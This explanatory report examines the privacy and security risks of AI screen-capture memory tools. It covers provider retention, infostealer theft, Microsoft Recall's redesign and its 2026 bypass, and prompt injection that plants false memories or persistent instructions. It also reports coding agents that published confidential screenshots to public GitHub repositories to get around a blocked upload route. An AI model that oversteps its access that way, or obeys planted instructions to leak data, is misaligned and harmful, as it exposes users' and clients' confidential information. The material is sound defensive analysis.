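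How OpenAI may use a client's document captured by Computer History, and how long it keeps the document, also depend on the type of account. OpenAI says it does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API by default. For a consultant with a personal Pro subscription, whether OpenAI trains on her data depends on her settings. Enterprise customers can also control how long OpenAI retains their data, but OpenAI doesn't list Business among the plans with that control. Computer History is available on Pro, Business and Enterprise. The *ChatGPT release notes* show that OpenAI extended it to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK a week after launch.

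### When another company runs the model

The time-tracking tool DoneThat sends screen captures to another company's model, so two companies handle them, each with its own storage, staff and legal obligations. If DoneThat deletes a capture immediately, that does not delete the model provider's copy. A contract between the two companies governs that copy, and the user may never see the contract.

Developers usually reach such a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opted in. But by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs may contain prompts, responses, and information derived from them, such as the results of automatic classifiers. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services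 or other people from harm.

Thirty days sounds short, but a tool that runs every day keeps adding new captures as the old ones expire. The number held at any time is roughly the number sent per day multiplied by the number of working days in the retention period:

96 captures a day × 21 working days ≈ 2,000 captures

This estimate is for a five-minute timer. A five-second timer could produce 5,760 captures a day, or about 120,000 over the same period. Both estimates assume that the tool sends every capture and that the logs keep the images. A tool that drops near-identical frames would send far fewer, but the provider would still hold a record of the user's most recent month of work.

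The abuse log may not be the only copy. OpenAI's Responses API also stores responses for at least 30 days by default, so that a developer's software can refer back to them. The developer can turn this off with a single setting, but the abuse log remains. Some other services keep data until the developer deletes it, including uploaded files, saved conversations and vector stores (collections of text that software can search by meaning). If a developer kept a user's memories in a vector store and forgot to delete them, they would stay there indefinitely.

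Anthropic and Google set their own terms for their models. If a small developer changes model provider, the retention period for the user's captures may change even though the app looks the same. A useful privacy policy would therefore name the provider and the retention terms that apply, as well as the developer's own deletion period.

### What zero retention leaves out

API customers can get stricter data retention terms from OpenAI if it approves them in advance. One option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. Zero Data Retention does the same and also overrides any request from the developer's software to store responses. For a screen-capture tool, either option avoids the month-long archive that builds up in the logs by default.

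OpenAI's zero data retention arrangement has exceptions. Services that aren't eligible for it, such as vector stores, may still store data for approved customers. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed a request, to speed up later requests that begin with the same material.

Another exception applies to images and files. OpenAI scans them for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags for manual review, even under Zero Data Retention. A capture contains the whole screen, so if the classifier wrongly flagged a family photo in one window, OpenAI would also keep a client's contract in the window beside it, and a reviewer might see both. OpenAI gives no error rate for the classifier, so it is hard to say how often this would happen.

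OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement for particular customers and models after written notice. In some cases, it then keeps the content in encrypted logs that people don't review unless the law requires it. In others, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A developer who promises users that "nothing is ever stored" is therefore promising more than OpenAI has agreed to.

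### Court orders to keep data

Nearly every deletion promise here has an exception for legal requirements, which can affect users who have nothing to do with the legal dispute. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, but did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that September, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside.

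The order ended months before OpenAI launched Chronicle, so it never applied to Chronicle's captures. A similar order today could easily cover chats that contain memories, because OpenAI already stores those chats. Captures and event files might be harder to reach because OpenAI says it discards them after processing, so a court would have to order it to start keeping them. The exception "unless required by law" would allow for such an order.

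### What a promise not to train covers

Training adjusts a model's internal weights using examples. A user might reasonably fear that a model trained on the takeover terms could later repeat some of them to a stranger. A promise not to train on them removes that risk if the company keeps it.

A promise not to train on a document doesn't stop the provider from storing it, letting staff review it, running classifiers on it or handing it over under a court order. It also doesn't protect a stored copy from theft. OpenAI's standard API terms, for example, rule out training by default but allow logs to be kept for 30 days. For most confidential documents, the stored copy is probably a greater danger than training, because it contains the exact text, while a model trained on the document once might never reproduce it.

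A chat can also remain available for training after the user deletes it. If the consultant's settings allow training and OpenAI has already de-identified her chat, deleting the chat doesn't remove the de-identified copy. De-identification may hide that she wrote about the deal, but it is less likely to hide the deal itself, because someone who knows the industry might recognise the buyer from the size of the offer and the planned date.

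### When sending a document breaks a confidence

A duty of confidence is an obligation not to disclose information received in trust. It can come from a contract, such as a non-disclosure agreement, or from the rules of a profession. Sending a document covered by this duty to a model provider may itself be a breach, even if the provider deletes the document within seconds and nobody reads it.

Much depends on the wording of the consultant's agreement. If it lets her firm share documents with suppliers who accept equivalent duties, a business account with suitable terms might qualify. Her personal Pro account probably wouldn't, because the firm has no contract with OpenAI for that account. If the agreement forbids disclosure to any third party without the client's written consent, even a business account with zero retention may not be enough, because short retention limits the damage from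 a disclosure but doesn't prevent the disclosure itself.

Firms already send client documents through outside email and cloud storage companies, and few clients complain, which suggests that using a model provider need not be a breach. But a firm normally chooses its email supplier, checks the contract and can tell clients about it. With background capture, a consultant may open a client's file only to check a date, and the software then sends part of it to a company the client has never heard of, without anyone deciding to disclose that document. With a tool like DoneThat, the client would have to accept two companies instead of one.

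The practical advice is more cautious than the product descriptions. Kaspersky recommends that doctors, lawyers and others bound by professional confidentiality limit Computer History or turn it off. Constantin reports that OpenAI itself recommends excluding apps that handle health, financial or personal data. In some professions, excluding those apps would leave out most of the working day, and the assistant would have little data to use.

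Ed Gaile, a solution architect at the software company Appfire, suggested a simpler, personal rule of thumb to Help Net Security. He would leave the feature off on a work computer if the user might have to defend the log "in a room". His examples were a client memo, a personnel note and a spreadsheet with real numbers. The log can remain a problem long after the provider has deleted its copy.

### Screenshots that AI agents made public

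Screenshots can also leak without any failure by the model provider. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, describes how AI coding agents posted more than 13,000 internal images to more than 900 public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations.

This happened when developers asked a coding agent to change the look of an app and show reviewers the result. GitHub lets people attach images to a proposed change through a web browser, but coding agents work through typed commands and couldn't use that feature. Some agents put the screenshots in a public repository instead, where anyone could see them.

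At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and uploaded screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The images were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a financial services firm, the exposed material included a withdrawal screen for a named client and two recorded walkthroughs of the system for moving money.

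The workaround also spread. At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill (a set of reusable instructions) to apply to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features weeks or months from release. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews.

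Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent identified the original repository as private, reasoned that reviewers would see the images only if it hosted them elsewhere, and created a public repository for them. This makes the explanation convincing, but a single demonstration can't show how often agents do this. Glow also doesn't report how many agents faced the same obstacle and found a safe solution or asked for help. Markovic (2026) points out in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that Glow did not name the affected organisations, so outsiders can't easily check the individual cases.

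In every case that Glow investigated, a developer had asked for proof that a visual change worked, and the screenshots were meant for colleagues. They usually showed one app under development, whereas a passive background capture may also show email, bank pages and a reminder from a clinic. Shorter retention by the model provider would not have helped, because the agent published the images from the developer's side.

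Security teams had difficulty finding the images, and they would have the same difficulty with background captures. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, so a search of the company's GitHub organisation would have missed them. Glow also warns that automatic scanners read text, not pixels. A scanner that would catch a customer's account number in a text file could miss it in a screenshot.

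A memory can also become public when a user shares a chat. Since August 2026, Codex users have been able to share a read-only snapshot of a conversation, which anyone with a personal link can open. OpenAI says that Codex removes known patterns of secrets, but that sensitive file paths, images and other content may remain. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, only signed-in members of the same workspace can open workspace links. Even then, if Codex had used the memory of the takeover in an answer, a consultant who shared the chat for its project plan could disclose the deal to colleagues who weren't supposed to know about it.

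## What can be taken from the user's own computer

The memory file about the takeover stays on the consultant's Mac until she deletes it, and Recall keeps its snapshots on the PC. Malware on the computer, or anyone who sits down at the keyboard, can therefore copy the record without access to the model provider's systems.

### Why the record is worth more than its sources

A thief who copied all the consultant's documents would have to search thousands of files to find the deal, and would miss anything she had only read in a browser. A screen record can hold the draft, the emails about it and the date of the signing in one place, in chronological order. Software can search the record for "acquisition" or "password" in seconds.

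The record may also contain things that no longer exist anywhere else. Kaspersky gives the example of self-destructing messages, whose sender does not know that the recipient's computer kept a copy. Security Affairs reported that the researcher Marc-André Moreau found a temporarily visible password stored as searchable text in the 2024 preview of Recall.

The text captured from a user's screen takes up little space. According to SecurityWeek, security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that several days of Recall data needed less than 100 KB. That figure must exclude the images, since Screenpipe puts a single compressed screenshot at about 80 KB. An ordinary home connection can upload 100 KB in under a second, so a user who notices the malware a minute later is too late to stop it from sending the text.

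With summaries like those of Computer History, a thief doesn't even have to search for useful information. Kaspersky says these files hold no passwords or card numbers, but probably enough detail for a criminal to write a convincing urgent email that appears to come from the user's boss. A request that names the right client and mentions this morning's draft is much harder to recognise as fraud than a generic one.

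### What disk encryption protects against

Disk encryption makes the data on a drive unreadable without the right key. This protects the data if someone steals a laptop while it is switched off or moves the drive to another machine. But once the user has logged in, the operating system automatically decrypts files for the programs the user runs, because they could not open the files otherwise.

The same applies to malware that the user starts by mistake. In an analysis of two malware families, Microsoft (2026) describes how users come to do this. Someone searches for a free utility, clicks a prominent result, and downloads a program that works as advertised but comes with an infostealer. Other websites trick visitors into running an attacker's command.

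Windows could encrypt the drive, but Recall added no encryption of its own, so any program running as the user could read its database as plain text. This is why early reports on Recall seemed to contradict each other. Android Authority's *Controversial Windows 11 Recall feature could help hackers steal your passwords* described the data as encrypted but easily accessible while the PC was in use, while Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, called the same database unencrypted.

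Hagenah published a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data and displayed it. The tool could also search the data for particular terms or summarize it, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool*. Beaumont tested an off-the-shelf infostealer. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a security product for companies, detected the malware only after it had sent the Recall data out.

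### How Microsoft redesigned Recall

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a series of protections, each of which addresses an attack that the earlier ones leave open.

Recall now encrypts each snapshot with its own key and encrypts its search index. If malware copies the files, the thief gets only encrypted data.

Malware that copies the encrypted files could also copy the keys if they were stored in another file. The new design protects the keys with the PC's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that keeps cryptographic keys out of reach of ordinary software. The keys are also tied to one user's sign-in identity. As a result, the files can't be decrypted on another computer or by another person with an account on the same PC.

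Recall still has to decrypt a snapshot to show or search it, which puts a readable copy in the computer's memory. Malware with administrator rights could normally read that copy. To prevent this, Recall decrypts and searches the data in an enclave, a region of memory that a hypervisor (software running beneath Windows) isolates from everything else. Even an administrator or the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, can't read this region.

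Malware might request the data from the enclave, as Recall does. To prevent this, the enclave releases data only after the user has signed in with Windows Hello, which checks a face or a fingerprint. This check should also stop a colleague who finds the PC unlocked from opening the data.

In the last attack, malware could wait on the PC until the user opens Recall, then request everything at once. Recall limits the number of requests and makes the user sign in again after a time. The background service that passes results out of the enclave also runs as a protected process, so other programs have great difficulty reading its memory. Windows protects antivirus software in the same way.

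Malware could try to weaken Recall's security settings instead of stealing the data. Recall keeps these settings inside the enclave, requires the user's approval to change them, and returns to secure defaults if it detects tampering.

### What Hagenah found in 2026

These protections don't extend to the program that draws Recall's timeline, which runs outside the enclave as an ordinary process and receives the snapshots and text after decryption. In March 2026, Hagenah showed Microsoft that other software running as the same user could get the data from that process. Such software needs no administrator rights and only has to wait until the user signs in to Recall.

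Hagenah did not break the encryption or the enclave, which he calls "rock solid". iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* quotes him as saying, "The vault door is titanium. The wall next to it is drywall." According to daily.dev, Beaumont independently confirmed the bypass and said it set off no antivirus alert.

According to Windows Central, the most recent snapshots and some information about the database were available even without a sign-in. A program could also delete the whole database without a sign-in, and iTnews points out that this could hamper a forensic investigation.

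### Whether this is a vulnerability

Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, four weeks after Hagenah's report, because the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". A spokesman later said that the behaviour did not bypass a security boundary, which is a barrier that a system's maker commits to defending. Windows separates users' accounts from one another, but it gives programs run by the same user a good deal of access to one another.

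There is a reasonable case for this position. Microsoft had written in 2024 that the timeline program was outside the enclave and treated as untrusted by design. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* argues that Recall protects data just as Microsoft always claimed. Malware running as the user can also copy documents and take its own screenshots, whether or not Recall is on.

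Malware that takes its own screenshots captures only what appears on screen after the infection. It can also get from Recall what the user saw long before then, including pages they have closed and files they have deleted, as far back as the user's settings keep snapshots.

Microsoft's 2024 description also gave users reason to expect more protection. It said that repeated sign-in restricts malware trying to "ride along" when the user signs in. "Restricts" is weaker than "prevents", but Hagenah's demonstration rides along in this way, and he says it can extract the full contents of the database. The limits on time and requests do not seem to have prevented that. Microsoft also wrote that snapshots are available "only after you authenticate", which is hard to reconcile with a program being able to obtain recent snapshots without a sign-in.

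Microsoft is probably right that the main attack falls within the boundary it had drawn. But Hagenah objects that "the trust boundary ends too early", as quoted by PC Gamer, and on this point he has the better argument. If the timeline program were protected like the background service, malware could still capture the screen while the user browsed old snapshots, but it would get only the ones the user opened. Such protection may be difficult to build for a program with a graphical interface, but it would greatly reduce what a thief could take.

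The redesign made Recall much safer than the preview, in which malware could copy everything at any time. Malware can now copy a smaller amount without a sign-in, but to get the rest it has to be running when the user signs in to Recall. Someone who turned Recall on and never opened it again would therefore expose much less than someone who searches it every day.

Little seems to have changed since April, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a fix. In September 2026, The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported that the company's position was the same. It also reported that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, which limits how many people the problem affects. *Windows 11* (2026), a German-language news item from November, reported that Microsoft apparently plans to make some changes and then offer Recall more widely. It is unclear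 whether those changes include the timeline program. Context Vault, the app Microsoft was testing in October, would leave a thief less to find because users choose what goes into it.

### Plain-text memory files

OpenAI protected its stored summaries far less. It kept Chronicle's files in ordinary folders and warned that other programs could open them. A thief would not have needed to find a key or wait for a sign-in to read the consultant's memory file.

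Computer History protects its short-lived raw events better, because it keeps them in the ChatGPT app's data container, which other apps can't open without the user's permission. But it still stores its memory files unencrypted in an ordinary folder, and these summaries last longer than the events and are far easier to read.

An advantage of plain text is that the consultant can open the file in any text editor, see what Codex would read, and correct a wrong guess or delete the sentence about the takeover. She doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's app to show her everything, which matters because Jarin and colleagues found that chat assistants had stored more about people than their visible memory lists showed.

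However, users could keep most of this advantage without leaving the files open to every program. Computer History already has a timeline where they can review and delete summaries. OpenAI could move the memory files into the container that holds the events, and add tools to edit and export them. An exported copy would be open to other programs, but it would exist only if the user chose to make one.

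Restricting which apps can open the memory files, like the restriction on the raw events, would suit an assistant better than copying Recall's sign-in. Recall needs to decrypt its data only when the user searches it, whereas Codex may use a memory in answering any prompt. A fingerprint check at every prompt would be tiresome, and one check each morning would leave the files unlocked all day. Rubín, in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, warns that an infostealer may still get encrypted data if an app unlocks it for any process running as the user.

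### What infostealers have taken so far

The clearest confirmed theft of an assistant's memory involved OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that does not depend on screen capture. It keeps its memories in plain-text files on the user's computer. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, warned in *ClawdBot* (January 2026) that such files would attract infostealers. ClawdBot was OpenClaw's earlier name.

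A month later, Hudson Rock found a real victim. Malware had taken an OpenClaw assistant's memory files, an access token and a private cryptographic key. Hudson Rock says the memory files probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar entries, but this seems to be an inference. The malware had no module built for OpenClaw. It collected the assistant's files while searching the computer for certain file types and folder names. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer active since 2018.

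Malware developers have since begun targeting AI tools too. Rubín, who leads a research team at the security company Gen Digital, found that several infostealers have rules for collecting local data from Claude, Codex, Cursor and other coding tools. Over three months, the company's software detected two of these infostealers, Amatera and Remus, among tens of thousands of Windows users. These are detections, which may overlap, rather than successful thefts.

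Kynx, an infostealer for Windows, has a module for stealing such data. SOCRadar's *Cracking Kynx* (2026) lists eight targets, including Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app. Chronicle ran only on Macs, and Computer History also runs only on Macs, so Kynx can't take their records from the computers it infects.

Djinn Stealer is more relevant here because it runs on macOS and Rubín associates it with the theft of Codex data. Chronicle stored its memory files inside Codex's folder, and Computer History does the same, so an infostealer that copied the whole folder would take them. Rubín doesn't specify which Codex files Djinn Stealer copies, so this route is plausible but unconfirmed.

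No public report appears to confirm that criminals have stolen a real user's Recall, Chronicle or Computer History data. Beaumont's theft of Recall data was a test he ran himself. Two warnings from Malwarebytes are predictions. In 2024 the company asked readers to imagine an infostealer with TotalRecall's abilities, and in 2026 its Mark Beare told Help Net Security that Computer History's files could give thieves a ready-made map of someone's workday. Kaspersky, Malwarebytes and Gen Digital sell protection against this kind of malware.

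Still, the predictions look sound. Rubín explains that many infostealers receive their target lists from the operator over the internet, so adding a new folder may take one configuration update and no new infections. In the first half of 2026, Gen Digital's software detected infostealers of all kinds on the computers of more than 3.3 million users. There may be no confirmed cases mostly because these features are new and few people have them. A victim would also have little reason to suspect that a memory file was among the stolen data.

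After a theft, Rubín advises victims to cancel their sessions and replace their keys from a clean device. This makes a stolen token useless, but the thief still knows about the takeover. The only effective protection for that kind of information is to have stored less of it before the theft, so Rubín considers reducing what a tool retains at least as important as encrypting it.

### People who share the computer

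Someone with access to an unlocked Mac can read the Computer History files without malware. Kaspersky estimates that a nosy coworker or relative could do so in five minutes, and recommends that anyone who lives with a controlling family member limit the feature or turn it off. Without these files, a snooper might have to search the browser, email and several messaging apps, and might find that the user had deleted the relevant messages.

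Recall gives better protection here because opening it requires a separate sign-in. After setup, however, Microsoft accepts a PIN as a fallback so that users don't lose their data if a camera or fingerprint reader breaks. A partner who knows the PIN may therefore be able to open the timeline, even though they would fail the face or fingerprint check.

Separate accounts help only if people use them. If a couple shares one account on a Mac, Computer History can record both of them in the same files, and each can read about the other. The partner who didn't turn the feature on may not know that a log of their messages exists.

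For Macs, Kaspersky recommends turning off automatic login and requiring a password as soon as the screensaver starts or the computer wakes. These settings keep a passing colleague out of an unattended computer, but not a partner who knows the password.

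## How text on the screen can mislead the assistant

Almost anyone can attempt prompt injection, because it requires only text on the user's screen, whereas an infostealer or a prying partner needs some access to the computer. An attacker can put the text there by writing a comment on a news site, buying an advert or sending an email.

The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens. An ordinary program keeps them apart, so a spreadsheet program doesn't delete a file just because a cell contains the words "delete this file". According to *SnapGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect injections, a typical web agent receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a history of earlier steps, and a screenshot of the current page at each step. The model uses all of this input to choose the next action, even though a stranger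 may have written part of the page.

Developers train models to follow the user and ignore instructions in web pages, but training only makes this behavior more likely. Software can put markers around untrusted text, but the markers are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. A post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the underlying problem: "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares prompt injection to phishing and calls resistance to it "a hard, open problem".

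### Why background capture gives attackers more chances

Background capture can pick up malicious text as soon as the user opens a page, whereas an ordinary chatbot receives it only if the user brings it in, for example by attaching a file or asking about a page. Suppose the consultant reads a news article about the company her client wants to buy. A comment below it instructs AI assistants to remember that their user wants a certain address added to all meeting invitations. She may scroll past the comment without reading it, but a capture taken while it is on the screen will include it.

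OpenAI advises people to give agents specific tasks, because a broad request such as "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. A background summariser has the even broader task of picking out whatever might be useful later, so it can't filter out the comment as irrelevant to a specific request.

If the comment's request gets into a memory file, it may not take effect until later, such as when the consultant schedules a meeting the following week. By then she has closed the page, and Chronicle would normally have deleted the capture. Deleting captures early protects her privacy, but it also removes the evidence of where a strange memory came from.

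Computer History's switch from screenshots to accessibility text rules out attacks that depend on an image's pixels. But web pages can contain descriptions for screen readers that sighted users never see. Since the feature records image captions, a page might be able to pass it text that isn't visible on the screen.

### False beliefs about the user

A profile can absorb false information without any attack on the AI. The phishing email in GUM's email study was presumably meant to fool a person, but GUM did not recognise it as a scam and used it to infer the participant's interests. The participant, who recognised the scam, said the resulting proposition had "a decently high confidence rating" but "wasn't accurate at all".

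Shaikh and colleagues warn that adverts and spam could rewrite a profile in the same way, and that attackers could exploit this. Their email test probably understates the problem, because participants exported only their primary inbox, without the promotions folder. Screens show adverts all day, and if GUM counted each appearance of the same advert as new evidence, its revision step could turn a company's marketing into a high-confidence statement about the user.

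Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested deliberate attempts to plant such beliefs, for example that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. They had one language model write malicious passages and another criticise the ones that failed, until they had a template that worked in many documents. They then added the template to news articles, legal filings, code and other texts, and gave these to six models that could save memories.

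For beliefs and preferences, the share of cases in which the models saved the planted memory ranged from 64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5). In later conversations on a related subject, the system retrieved the memory 90–95% of the time, and it then affected 42–85% of the conversations. Unrelated conversations rarely triggered it. Combining the stages, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that 41–74% of attacks would succeed when the later conversation is on a related subject.

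They also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that they work on real products but doesn't give a typical success rate.

### Instructions that stay in memory

A planted memory can also contain instructions for the assistant. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a blog post published soon after ChatGPT gained a memory in 2024, showed that a shared Google document or an uploaded image could make ChatGPT save false memories or delete all its existing ones. Web pages worked less reliably. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* reported that the researcher, Johann Rehberger, could plant an instruction that made ChatGPT send both sides of every later conversation to an attacker's server.

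ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when this happened, and Rehberger advised users to click on the message and check what had changed. A background summariser writes memories while the user is doing something else, so there is no reply where such a message would naturally appear.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested stored instructions on two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each running three models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. They hid rules in the middle of ordinary quiz questions and worded them as if the user had written them. The user gave the agent the questions as plain text, a PDF or an image. One rule made the agent add an attacker's account to every new calendar event.

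The agents stored the rule in 91–99% of the text cases, 62–67% of the PDF cases and 48–55% of the image cases. Once the rule was in memory, a matching request in a new session caused Claude Code to leak information 82% of the time and OpenClaw 56% of the time. Claude Code wasn't running an Anthropic model in this test, so the result is weak evidence about Claude's resistance.

Huang and colleagues suggest that images worked less well because the agent had to open them with a separate tool, which made it more likely to treat their content as untrusted. A capture tool may put screenshots directly into the model's input, which would remove that protection.

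### Actions with the assistant's other permissions

The most serious outcome is that the assistant acts on such text, for example by sending a file or running a command. Help Net Security quotes a warning for Computer History that is nearly identical to OpenAI's Chronicle warning about malicious websites, but it names ChatGPT as well as Codex. According to IT Brief Australia, the warning covers content in apps as well as websites, so a chat message or shared document could also carry an attack.

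An instruction planted in on-screen text can distort the assistant's answers. If the assistant can also send email, the instruction could cause it to send out the takeover terms in its memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured this with 200 false memories meant to trigger actions, such as uploading the user's exported files to an outside address. These were harder to plant than false preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of them, but GPT-5.4 saved 97%. Once a model had retrieved such a memory for a related task, it acted on it 60–89% of the time. Sonnet had the lowest rate, 60%, so a model that rarely saves false memories may still act on them often.

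There is less evidence of real attacks. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection widely. Pulipaka and colleagues cite later industry research on websites that plant recommendations in assistants' memories, including a report from Microsoft's security researchers.

### What tests with screenshots have measured

Most tests of injection through screenshots use agents that operate a device. *MIRAGE* (2026) placed malicious text in parts of ten mobile apps where ordinary users can post, and showed five models one altered screenshot per test. GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.5V and three sizes of Qwen3-VL were all vulnerable. How realistic the screenshot looked didn't predict whether the attack worked, so a filter that flags odd-looking screens would miss many attacks.

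An attack may not need readable words. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a small image patch, optimised to mislead the model, in screenshots for open computer-use agents. Across 600 cases, the success rate fell from 84.5% at the first stage to 47.0% and then to 20.3% for the full chain from the screenshot to a real effect on the computer. The drop matters less for passive capture, because the attack only has to make a summariser write the wrong sentence, without getting it to click in the right place.

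Newer commercial models do much better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests that let attackers refine their attacks. The attackers had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer, and ten at each of 129 browser environments. In the browser tests, the model saw the attack in a screenshot or by reading the page. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack when the models used extended reasoning.

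| Model | Computer use, no added safeguards | Browser, no added safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of them were in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%, so a low average doesn't rule out a situation in which an attack works fairly often.

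Progress has still been fast. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once within 200 attempts, which would be 11 of 14 scenarios. If the tests were comparable, the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell from 11 to one in about five months.

The risk therefore depends heavily on the model. In a separate test with 28 scenarios, Anthropic found that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable version. Chronicle let users pick the model that wrote their memories, and OpenAI's example of this setting used a "mini" model. Someone who picked a model that used less of their allowance may have made their memories easier to poison. A product can also switch models by itself. Anthropic explains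 in its system card for the later Claude Fable 5.1 that some blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, the weakest model in the table.

### Whether any test covers passive capture

No published test appears to have put an instruction on the screen of someone using a background capture tool and tracked whether it reached the memory file and later sessions. In the memory experiments, the user gave the document to the assistant, and in the screenshot experiments, an agent was already carrying out a task.

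*PerceptFence* (2026) comes closest to testing this problem under passive capture. It describes software that controls what an AI assistant receives from a shared screen, and its test scenarios include on-screen instructions, some of them encoded. As in passive capture, the assistant sees the screen without the user asking about each item. But the scenarios are synthetic, and the user decides when to start sharing.

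A rough estimate has to combine results from different systems. Suppose a malicious comment stays on the screen for 30 seconds. A five-minute timer has a 10% chance of capturing it. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents stored about 50% of the rules they received as images, and a stored rule worked about 70% of the time on average. That gives

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 3.5%

With a five-second timer, which is certain to capture the comment, the result is 35%. Both figures are probably too high for a current commercial model. The 50% comes from files the user asked the agent to read, whereas a comment is only one of many things on a crowded screen. But an attacker can put the same comment where thousands of people will see it, so even a much lower rate could be worthwhile for the attacker.

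### Marking captured text as untrusted

One defence is to put markers around outside text and tell the model not to obey it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this defence, and also compared models that saved their own memories against a separate memory manager that monitored the conversation. The table shows how often the planted beliefs and preferences got into memory.

| Model | Saves its own memories | Separate memory manager | Outside text marked | Marked, with extra warnings |
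|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 69.6% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 78.8% | 68.2% |

Marking worked very well for four of the six models and poorly for the other two. Attackers can also adapt. Another defence used an automatically refined set of warnings, but a new version of the attack raised the rate for Kimi from 6.2% to 64.6%.

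The good results would be hard to repeat with screen capture, because the markers came with an order not to form any memories from the marked text. A capture tool forms nearly all its memories from what is on the screen, so the same order would switch the feature off. A milder order, to record facts but ignore instructions, would keep the feature working but would not have stopped the phishing email from misleading GUM, because the email gave it no instructions.

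Deciding what to mark is also hard because a screenshot can combine the consultant's own draft and a stranger's comment in one image. Accessibility text makes this easier because the software can trace each piece of text to the app and field it came from.

### Separating the summariser from the tools

Chronicle wrote its memories using sandboxed agents, which were restricted in what they could do. If such an agent can't send email or run commands outside its sandbox, a malicious page it reads can't make it do so. But the agent may copy the page's instructions into a memory file, which Codex later reads with all its usual permissions. The post that Willison quotes makes the same point about summarising a conversation: "The summary includes the injection."

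Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that a malicious comment on a blog or news site could lead ChatGPT to save an instruction that later leaked the user's memories. The attack worked even though ChatGPT browsed the web with a separate model that had no access to those memories.

A stricter design would let the summariser fill in only fixed fields, such as the app, the file and the time spent. This would leave little room for an instruction, although a stranger could still put one in the title of a web page or the name of a shared file. The memories would lose the explanations that make them useful.

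### Recording where each memory came from

If each memory had a label showing its source, the assistant could treat text the user typed differently from text on a web page. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes labels that record a memory's type, its risk and how far to trust its source. Before the agent uses a memory, a second check rejects it if it is irrelevant to the request, contains an instruction, contradicts other information or comes from an untrusted source. In one example, the check blocks a memory that would have redirected the user's messages.

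Labeling stored items by source gives the system a second chance to stop an attack. A warning in the prompt often doesn't provide that chance. Huang and colleagues found that a warning reduced the number of rules stored but gave little protection against those already in memory. Labels would also help with cleanup, because the user could delete everything that came from one site.

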